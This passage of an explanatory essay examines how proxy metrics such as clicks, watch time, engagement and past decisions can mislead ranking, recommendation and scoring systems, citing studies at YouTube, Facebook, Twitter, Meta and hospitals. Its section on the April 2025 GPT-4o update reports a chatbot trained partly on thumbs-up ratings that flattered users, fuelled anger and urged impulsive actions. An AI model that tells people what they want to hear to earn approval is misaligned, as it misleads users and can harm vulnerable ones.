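This fits Google's finding that ad quality matters a great deal. It also suggests that clicks partly reflect whether an ad suits the person who sees it, since people clicked less on ads meant for others. The small effect of hiding ads doesn't contradict Google's research on the number of ads, because Google measured people's willingness to click and this experiment measured how long they stayed. People can learn to ignore ads on Facebook without spending less time there.

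### Scoring a new system on old clicks

Companies usually score a new system on stored clicks before they run an A/B test. *Production Ranking Systems* (2019), a review of how companies build such systems, reports that a new model has to show a significant improvement on stored data before it gets a live test.

As with the film recommender, the records cover only what the old system showed. Suppose a news site showed story E in 900 visits and story F in 100. E got 27 clicks (a CTR of 3%) and F got 6 (6%). A simple offline test might count how many of the recorded clicks a new system would have predicted. A system that always picks E gets 27 right, and one that always picks F gets 6. The test therefore favours E by more than four to one, although F is twice as likely to get a click when shown.

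This is similar to the Amazon contest, in which a planner did well if its routes resembled the drivers' old ones. If the new system picks a story that the old one never showed, there are no recorded clicks on it, so the choice looks like a mistake.

Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to clicks on items that the old system was unlikely to show:

estimated CTR = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × q(aᵢ | xᵢ) / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

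Here n is the number of recorded visits, and xᵢ is what the site knew about the visitor on visit i. The site showed item aᵢ, and rᵢ is 1 if the visitor clicked and 0 otherwise. The old system showed that item to that visitor with probability p, and the new system would show it with probability q.

In the example, the old system showed F with probability 0.1. To estimate the CTR of a system that always shows F, we weight each click on F by 1/0.1 = 10 and each click on E by zero. The estimate is 6 × 10 / 1,000 = 6%, which is F's actual CTR.

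The method works because the old system's preferences cancel out. If c(a) is the chance of a click on item a, then the average contribution from a visit is

Σ p(a) × c(a) × q(a) / p(a) = Σ q(a) × c(a)

where both sums run over all the items. The right-hand side is the CTR that the new system would get.

The cancellation fails if p is zero for an item that the new system would show. Many sites always show the items with the highest predicted scores, so p is zero for everything else. Sites can avoid this by showing some items at random, but some of those items will be worse than the ones they replace.

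A very small p also makes the estimate unreliable. Suppose the old system showed F with a probability of 0.001, and showed it once in 1,000 visits. The estimated CTR is then either 0% or 100%, depending on whether that one visitor clicked. Analysts can cap the weights to prevent such large swings, but this brings back some of the bias towards the old system.

The recorded probabilities also have to be right. If the site recorded 0.1 for F when the true figure was 0.2, F would get about 12 clicks instead of 6, each with a weight of 10, and the estimate would be 12% instead of 6%. Estimating clicks for whole pages is harder still, because ten stories can appear in about 3.6 million different orders, and the records will contain almost none of the orders that a new system might choose. Analysts often deal with this by assuming that a click on one story doesn't depend on the other stories, though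 a very dull story can make its neighbours look better.

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts clicks. It can give the right answer on average if either the probabilities or the model's predictions are correct, but may be unreliable if both are somewhat wrong.

Voice shopping is especially difficult because customers may hear only one or two products. *External evaluation of ranking models under extreme position bias* (Fairstein) explains that any new ranking would normally need a live test, and proposes a separate model to predict how many purchases the ranking would lead to. It reports that the predictions were accurate when compared with real customers' purchases.

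None of these corrections changes which outcome the site measures. If the site also records who finishes each article, it can set rᵢ to 1 for finishing instead of clicking, and the formula will estimate the share of visitors who finish. But the records come from people used to the old system, so they can't show how habits would change over several months with the new one.

### How well offline scores predict live results

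Despite these problems, offline scores often pick the better system. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 offline metrics with live results from Amazon's product search, using 114 pairs of ranking models. For each pair, the researchers showed each shopper a single list that mixed the two models' results, and measured which model led to more purchases. This method, called interleaving, needs far fewer shoppers than an A/B test.

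Many of the best metrics were versions of NDCG, which gives a ranking more credit for putting relevant products near the top. It starts by adding up

gain(yⱼ) / log₂(1 + j)

for each position j, where yⱼ is the relevance of the product in that position. A product that somebody bought might count for 1 in first place and 0.5 in third. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

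For the best metrics, the model with the higher offline score also did better live in 94% of all pairs and in 97% of the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference. That agreement is high, but it doesn't show that clicks would do as well, because both the offline labels and the live results were about purchases. The percentages also don't measure whether a metric predicted how much better a model would be.

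Correcting a known bias does not necessarily make a metric better at choosing between systems. Agreement was lower when the researchers labeled each product with its estimated probability of purchase, corrected for position. Metrics that used these labels picked the better model in only 66% to 78% of the pairs with a significant difference, possibly because the estimates were too noisy for products that few people had seen.

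Studies that used clicks had more mixed results. *An Ensemble-based Approach to Click-Through Rate Prediction for Promoted Listings at Etsy* (2017) found that offline AUC gains of more than 1% consistently led to significant CTR gains in A/B tests. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) also found that offline scores were "extremely predictive" of clicks in A/B tests. But Pinterest mainly judged its rankings by how often people saved an image, and the offline scores did not predict saves well. An offline test that predicts clicks very well may therefore not show whether a new ranking will achieve what the company wants.

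Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, used one model at the German online retailer OTTO to give different groups of shoppers different recommendations, each of which did well on a different offline metric. They found significant relationships between these metrics and the number of items sold, the share of clickers who bought something, and CTR. Measuring purchases after a click as well as CTR would reveal a system that attracts many clicks from people who don't buy.

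Offline metrics may also be more useful for some parts of a system than for others. Advertising systems often collect possible ads from several sources, then narrow the list. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) found that offline metrics generally correlated more strongly with revenue at the narrowing stage than at the collecting stage. When many sources supply ads, improving one of them may have little effect on what users see.

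*AliExpress Learning-To-Rank* (2020) found that a model that estimated how well whole lists of products would perform predicted A/B results more consistently than a standard measure of ranking accuracy. This makes sense if shoppers compare products, since whether a product is a good choice may depend on what else is on the page.

In *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) tested eleven recommenders on simulated users in six environments. Better offline scores were associated with better online performance, but the gains shrank as the scores improved. The ranking of the recommenders also changed with how much data they started with.

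Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested versions of an AI assistant at Meta on 4,832 fixed examples, without using any old clicks. A model scored each answer by the estimated chance that the user would return within six hours. The researchers used earlier experiments to convert these scores into predictions about live engagement, then checked the predictions against 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests.

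The unconverted scores predicted a significant change in the wrong direction in 31 comparisons, and the converted scores never did. The researchers made the predictions before the experiments but chose how to analyse them afterwards. The predictions were more accurate when the two versions used models of different capability, which is probably the easier case. The method doesn't need clicks, but it still predicts engagement, not whether the assistant's answers were correct.

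These comparisons with real users cover only systems that companies were willing to test live. If a company rejects every model with a low offline score, it never finds out how many of those models users would have preferred. It could check by occasionally running a small A/B test on a model that did badly offline but seems safe to try.

### Where CTR works well

Click-through rate is a good proxy when a click is very close to the outcome. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test of six designs for a "Find a home" box on Microsoft's property website. People who clicked went to partner sites, which paid Microsoft a referral fee. The winning design increased revenue by almost 10% because more people clicked.

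CTR can also work when a click is only the first step, as long as people who click behave similarly afterwards whichever option they saw. Suppose a charity tries two colours for a button that leads to the same donation page. If 10% of clickers donate with either colour, the colour with the higher CTR also brings in more donors. The donation rate is much more likely to differ between two headlines that promise different things.

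The comparison is fairer when each visitor is randomly shown one of the two options in the same position, because neither option benefits from a better place on the page. The site should still check what people do after clicking. A very large button at the bottom of a phone screen might get many accidental taps, and a partner that pays for each visitor would probably lower its fee once it noticed that few of these visitors were looking for a home.

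## What replaced the click: watch time, engagement and user approval

Video sites, like news sites, have trouble with misleading titles. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), YouTube describes a tennis fan who clicks on video after video promising highlights of a Wimbledon match, but finds only people talking about it.

In March 2012, YouTube began to choose its recommendations by watch time. Its engineers favoured videos that lengthened a person's whole visit, including whatever they watched next. Some creators had been shortening their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, and others had been padding theirs. YouTube warned them in a post that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, that neither change would necessarily help.

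Views immediately fell by 20%. An engineer who worked on the change told Business Insider that he felt some panic until the data showed that just as many people were visiting the site and that watch time was rising. If YouTube had still judged itself by views, it would probably have reversed the change.

The switch to watch time made it less profitable to trick people into clicking. YouTube also took the increase in watch time as a sign that viewers were happier, but this is weak evidence, because the software was now designed to raise watch time. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom Thomas and Uminsky cite, argues that the new metric rewarded conspiracy theories. If a video convinces people that the rest of the media is lying, they may spend more time on YouTube.

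YouTube disputes this. It says that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views on average than those saying it is round, and that most viewers don't want such recommendations. But a recommender could still find the few people who would watch flat-earth videos for hours. YouTube's better evidence, also from its own figures, is that when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. In that case, watch time and the quality of recommendations seem to have improved together.

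### When more use brings less benefit

People sometimes keep watching when they would rather stop. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person who acts partly on impulse and partly on reflection. On reflection, the person weighs the value of the next post against other ways to spend the time, but on impulse they continue if the post is tempting.

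Here is a simplified version. A feed contains some useful posts, each worth 3 points to the user, followed by posts worth nothing. Every post costs 1 point of time. The user would like to stop when the useful posts run out, but each time there is a probability p that impulse carries them on to another post. On average they view

p / (1 − p)

extra posts. The company can lengthen visits by adding useful posts or by making the feed more tempting:

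| Feed | Useful posts | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More useful | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 35 |
| More tempting | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |

Both changes raise the number of posts viewed from 11 to 19, so a company that measures only usage can't tell them apart. But one makes the user much better off and the other makes them worse off.

If p rises to 0.96, the user views 34 posts and the net benefit falls to −4. They would be better off never opening the app, and a user who realises this may delete it. Kleinberg and his colleagues find the same pattern in their full model, where engagement can climb steadily until people suddenly quit, so a company that relied on engagement would get no warning.

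The model treats the reflective judgment as the person's real interest. That is reasonable for someone who wanted to sleep but watched videos until 3 a.m., but less obviously right for someone who planned to watch a lecture, watched comedy instead and enjoyed it.

### Asking people whether it was worth it

YouTube responded by surveying some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts the time spent watching a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Because most people don't fill in surveys, YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would rate each video. It checks the predictions against survey answers that it kept out of the training data.

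Suppose someone will watch 20 minutes of one video, with a 40% chance of rating it highly, and 12 minutes of another, with an 80% chance. The expected valued watch time is 20 × 0.4 = 8 minutes for the first video and 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 minutes for the second. The second video therefore ranks higher by valued watch time, even though the person will watch the first for longer.

This should catch a lot of viewing that people regret, but that depends on whether viewers who answer surveys resemble those who don't. Testing on held-out answers can't show whether they do, because those answers also come from people who responded.

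YouTube acknowledges that a viewer may also be very happy with a video that misinforms them, such as a flat-earth video, but it doesn't want to recommend such videos. For news and information, it therefore has human evaluators judge videos and channels by published guidelines, then trains software to imitate their judgments. These judgments can override clicks, watch time and surveys. YouTube now has at least three proxies for a good recommendation, and someone has to decide which should take priority when they conflict.

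### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook tried to replace passive viewing with conversation. In January 2018, it announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook, would favour posts that friends were likely to discuss (Mosseri, 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Posts from friends and family would take priority over those from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

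Internal documents described by Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company worried that people might eventually leave. It called the new measure "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and awarded points as follows:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
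| Significant comment, message or reshare, or a reply saying whether one will attend an event | 30 |

Multipliers then depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The points measured how much activity a post prompted and did not distinguish a friendly conversation from an argument. A BuzzFeed post listing things white people are guilty of saying attracted 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all the comments counted as significant, they earned as many points as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

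Emoji reactions had the same problem. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook gave each one, whether an angry face or a heart, five times the weight of a like because reactions suggested that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

By Facebook's own measures, the change did much of what the company wanted. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day, although they spent less time there. People also found posts from close friends more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Zuckerberg had promised that time on Facebook would be more valuable, and the surveys measure that more directly than the number of comments does.

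A drop in time spent is hard to interpret. Fortune (2018) reported a fall of about 5% in the month of the announcement, which was probably too early for the new ranking to have caused most of it.

Publishers and politicians adapted to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80% because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and blaming Facebook was convenient for them. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise came in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence, which could have caused much of it.

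Experiments that removed parts of the formula are more convincing. One part, "downstream MSI", ranked a post higher if software predicted that people would share or comment on it as it spread from user to user. In early tests, reducing this boost for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The journalists Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that Facebook later cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active as before.

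An internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, shows how the company could separate the effects. It proposed a month-long test in countries at risk of violence. One group would lose the downstream boost, two would get different limits on how fast or how far reshared posts could spread, and a fourth would serve as a comparison.

When Facebook's integrity team proposed removing the downstream boost more widely, Zuckerberg said he was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI. A metric the company had introduced to improve people's well-being had become a reason to reject a change meant to protect them. He may also have thought the lost interactions were valuable in themselves.

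Most of this evidence comes from leaked memos, which often record one employee's opinion. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* reports a former integrity worker's view that outsiders easily misread these memos because of the company's internal posting culture. Employees also defended ranking in some of the documents. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a 2018 presentation whose author called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". When Facebook turned ranking off, people immediately used the site less.

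The same author thought ranking could also lead people to share fewer personal things. If software hides dull posts, adding a distant acquaintance as a friend has no downside, so a "friend" becomes somebody who might one day post something interesting. Other employees disagreed in the comments.

Facebook also turned to surveys. Its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) explains that the company began asking people that year to list their closest friends, and looked for patterns that close friends had in common, such as appearing in the same photos. This improves predictions of whom people want to hear from, but doesn't establish whether a particular argument in the comments benefited them.

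### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Twitter, now X, allowed a more direct comparison because users could choose between an engagement-based feed and a chronological one. In April 2023, its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweets, replies and staying on the tweet for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on Twitter with the engagement-based feed than with the chronological one.

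Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them from view during collection. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

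Effects are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed. A positive number means more of something in the engagement-based feed:

| Measure | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
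| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

An "out-group" here means people on the opposite political side. Readers felt happier with the engagement-based feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected the feed to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, since Twitter presumably wanted readers to come back.

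The last two rows show that engagement can be a reasonable proxy overall but a bad one for a particular subject. People slightly preferred the algorithm's selection across all tweets, but they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets. A company that looked only at the overall average would miss the problem with politics.

The chronological feed came from the same accounts and was less angry, which makes it less likely that angry tweets dominated just because people follow angry accounts. If people had secretly wanted the angriest tweets from those accounts, they might also have asked for more of them. This evidence doesn't prove that the algorithm exploited people's impulses.

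### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't. The ten tweets with the most points became the new feed, with ties broken at random.

The tweets in this selection were less angry, sad and anxious than those in the engagement-based feed, and made readers happier. They were also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because the selection showed fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of tweets in both.

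Part of what people said they wanted was to hear less from those they disagreed with. Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either political side. The feed based on stated preferences was better if the outcome is a pleasant visit, but it may have been worse if the outcome also includes understanding one's opponents.

When several tweets had the same number of points, the researchers chose those without hostility towards an out-group instead of choosing at random. This small change greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The researchers tested it on a small pool of tweets, about half of which had already been through Twitter's engagement ranking. With millions of tweets to choose from, the platform might find polite posts from the other side that readers would welcome.

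The study's main comparison also has limits. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% compared with 43%). They judged tweets one at a time rather than scrolling past them. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, since people follow accounts that Twitter has shown them and writers learn what gets attention. The true effect of engagement ranking could therefore be larger than measured.

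### Changing real feeds

A bad feeling after reading a tweet may pass within hours. To find out whether ranking has more lasting effects, researchers have to change what people see for days or weeks.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) had 1,256 users of X install a browser extension in the weeks before the 2024 American presidential election. For ten days, the extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel about 2 points colder.

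The effect is small, but the experiment changed only a small share of each feed for ten days. It also didn't need X's cooperation, so the company had no say in which results were published.

Longer experiments have found smaller effects. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, who changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties. Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts directly, whereas replacing an entire ranking changes many things at once, and their effects may partly cancel out. None of these experiments changes what publishers write, because publishers have no reason to adapt to a feed that only a few thousand people see.

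*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Germain Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment in 2023 that assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm used X more, and their opinions on some current political issues became more conservative. Their hostility towards the other party didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because users had already followed new accounts while it was on. This supports the concern about Milli's chronological baseline, that an algorithm can keep influencing a feed after somebody turns it off.

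### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

Makers of chatbots can ask users for approval directly. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under each answer. A rating seems closer to the outcome than a click or a minute of viewing, since the user has read the answer, but people also often like being told they are right, which can affect how they rate it.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

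OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An invented example shows how a useful extra signal can change the result. Suppose an honest answer to a question about a business plan scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 7 and 9:

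| Weight on quality and approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% and 10% | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 70% and 30% | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one when approval has a small weight, but with a larger weight training rewards flattery, even though quality remains the main part of the score.

OpenAI's explanation is similar. It believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. Changes to the chatbot's memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

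The offline evaluations generally looked good because none of the tests used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy. They covered mathematics, coding, general chat and similar abilities, and a model can do well at all of these and still tell people what they want to hear.

The A/B test looked good for a different reason. OpenAI compared versions by users' ratings, their preferences between two answers, and how much they used the chatbot. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce more flattery, and a test that counts thumbs-ups will show an improvement.

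Some expert testers had noticed that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI went with the numbers over their impressions and released the update. Many users complained within days. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began to restore an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

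OpenAI has since made sycophancy tests part of its launch process. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

### Return visits

OpenAI also measured behaviour beyond one conversation. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were also more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits therefore do not prove that the first answer was good, even though Bing found them a more useful measure than the number of searches.

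An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure, saying that people return to ChatGPT when it is useful. That is surely true of many visits, such as those of a programmer who gets working code every morning. But the measure would also count the visits of a lonely person who returns every evening to a chatbot that agrees with everything they say.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, the opposite of what we would expect if more use meant more benefit. The finding doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems, since people who are already lonely or distressed may use a chatbot more.

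Experiments on flattery come closer to showing cause and effect. In two experiments covered by Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who used a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They were also more likely to say they would use it again. If people act on these intentions, a company that chooses the chatbot versions that bring users back will tend to choose flattering ones, which will do some harm to its users' relationships.

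An evaluation method at Meta predicts engagement without a live test. Li and colleagues divide such a method into three links: from the training label to the desired outcome, from the trained scorer to the behaviour of new models, and from average scores to the results of experiments. They warn that improving a later link can't repair an earlier one. Their own label is whether a user returns within six hours, and they didn't separately test whether it tracks the desired outcome. Someone might return that soon because an answer was useful, or because it was wrong and they had to ask again.

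Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often the chatbot was the cause. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, and even if all seven gave the new version a thumbs-down, the average rating would hardly move.

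In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as its standard model. GPT-5 was less validating and did better in independent tests of how it handled mental health, but some users found it cold. By October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

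## Agreement with past decisions as a measure of accuracy

Institutions that judge people usually have many past decisions to compare new ones against. In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the first sift of applications. This sift eliminated about three-quarters of applicants, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded the forms, then wrote rules that imitated their grading. He wanted to save time and hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

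In 1979 the school had the program and the human assessors grade the same applicants. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program and the assessors agreed 90 to 95% of the time. But *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the figure as a correlation with the panel's gradings. Two sets of grades can be closely correlated and still put many borderline applicants on opposite sides of the cut-off. The result satisfied the school, and by 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

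The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by an average of 3. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) describes discovering this in 1986, when he was a senior lecturer at the school. He asked the administrator running the program, William Evans, to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The scores were 19 and 37. A lower score was better, so the man would get an interview and the woman would not. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties.

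Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of discrimination in 1988. Up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. A minister's answer in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament, confirms that the school accepted the finding.

### Why the close match was a warning

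Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program added no bias and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The assessors had been marking down women and people with foreign names, so a program could not match all their grades without doing the same.

Suppose the assessors discriminated as much as the program later did, and the school held 500 interviews a year. A fair program would give interviews to the 60 applicants who had wrongly missed out, and 60 others would lose theirs. It would disagree with the panel on 120 of the 2,000 applicants and agree on the other 94%. It could agree more often only by restoring some of the discrimination. 94% is also within the range of agreement rates that IEEE Spectrum reports for the real program, so the school could not have used the rate to tell a fair program from a discriminatory one.

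The school missed other chances to find the fault. Some staff reviewed the program and noticed the rules about names and birthplaces. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and had only a marginal effect. His reply treated the panel's habits as a justification for copying them. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, according to Collier.

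St George's also had a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools, about 12% compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Its assessors may therefore have been less biased than those elsewhere, but its program turned their bias into written rules that an investigator could read.

### A decision is not an outcome

St George's wanted good doctors, but it scored the program on whether it picked the people the panel would have picked. Here is an invented example with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which the panel got 900 right:

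| Model | Agrees with the panel | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every decision | 1,000 | 900 |
| Corrects 50 of the panel's mistakes | 950 | 950 |
| Adds 50 mistakes of its own | 950 | 850 |
| Always right | 900 | 1,000 |

The model that is always right has the lowest agreement. The two models that agree with the panel 95% of the time differ by 100 correct decisions. In general,

accuracy = p − d + 2w

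where p is the share of decisions the panel got right, d is the share of cases in which the model disagrees with the panel, and w is the share in which it disagrees and the panel was wrong. An agreement score measures only d. To find w, somebody has to discover which of the panel's decisions were mistakes.

Not all mistakes affect a trained model in the same way. Suppose the grade D that an assessor gives is

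D = Q + B + e

where Q is what the applicant deserves, B is a bias that applies to everyone in the applicant's group, and e is random error, such as the assessor's mood that day. A model that learns from many grades predicts their average for similar applicants. The random errors largely cancel out, but the bias does not. If a woman deserves 70 points, the assessors routinely take 10 points off women, and their moods shift grades by up to 15 points either way, the model will predict about 60. Its grades will be more consistent than any assessor's and just as unfair.

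*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a similar problem for yes-or-no labels, using the example of a biased hiring manager who scores résumés. The manager labels some qualified members of one group "unqualified" but never labels an unqualified person "qualified". If 20 of the group's 100 qualified members are mislabelled, a model that recognises all 100 will appear to make 20 errors. Fairness criteria computed from the same labels also count those 20 correct answers as errors.

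### When the record measures something else

Even a label that is not a decision about the person may measure something other than what the designers want. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses. They choose the patients with a type of software that industry estimates say is applied to about 200 million people a year.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The product scored patients by their predicted medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

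The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. At the 97th percentile of the software's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than white patients with the same score. The software did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted its label, cost, well. Black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs a year later. At the median score, these were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Poor patients have more difficulty getting to a clinic, and some Black patients distrust doctors or receive different treatment from them. An accurate prediction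 of costs therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. They then looked at the patients with the highest 3% of scores:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
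| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients and changed the other columns much less. A hospital that compared the models by predicted cost would choose the one trained on cost and might never learn how different the groups were.

News reports often quote a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%. That comes from a separate simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The simulation measures the size of the gap, whereas the 26.7% comes from a model that a hospital could use.

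Doctors did little to correct the scores. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the people with the worst predicted health within each range of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

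The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy and, like the stroke codes, may miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The researchers accepted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. That assumption would need a separate test.

Adding information to a model does not necessarily help when its label is wrong. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* revisits the health-cost case and concludes that designers should leave out a risk factor if, given everything else in the model, it pushes the proxy in one direction and the outcome in the other. Suppose that people who live far from a hospital spend less on care but are slightly sicker. Including distance would make cost predictions more accurate but lower the scores of people who need more help.

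### Knee pain that radiologists' grades missed

An expert's assessment can also omit something important. Black patients in the United States report more pain from knee osteoarthritis than white patients do, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same severity grade. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the grades may not reflect a problem in the knee.

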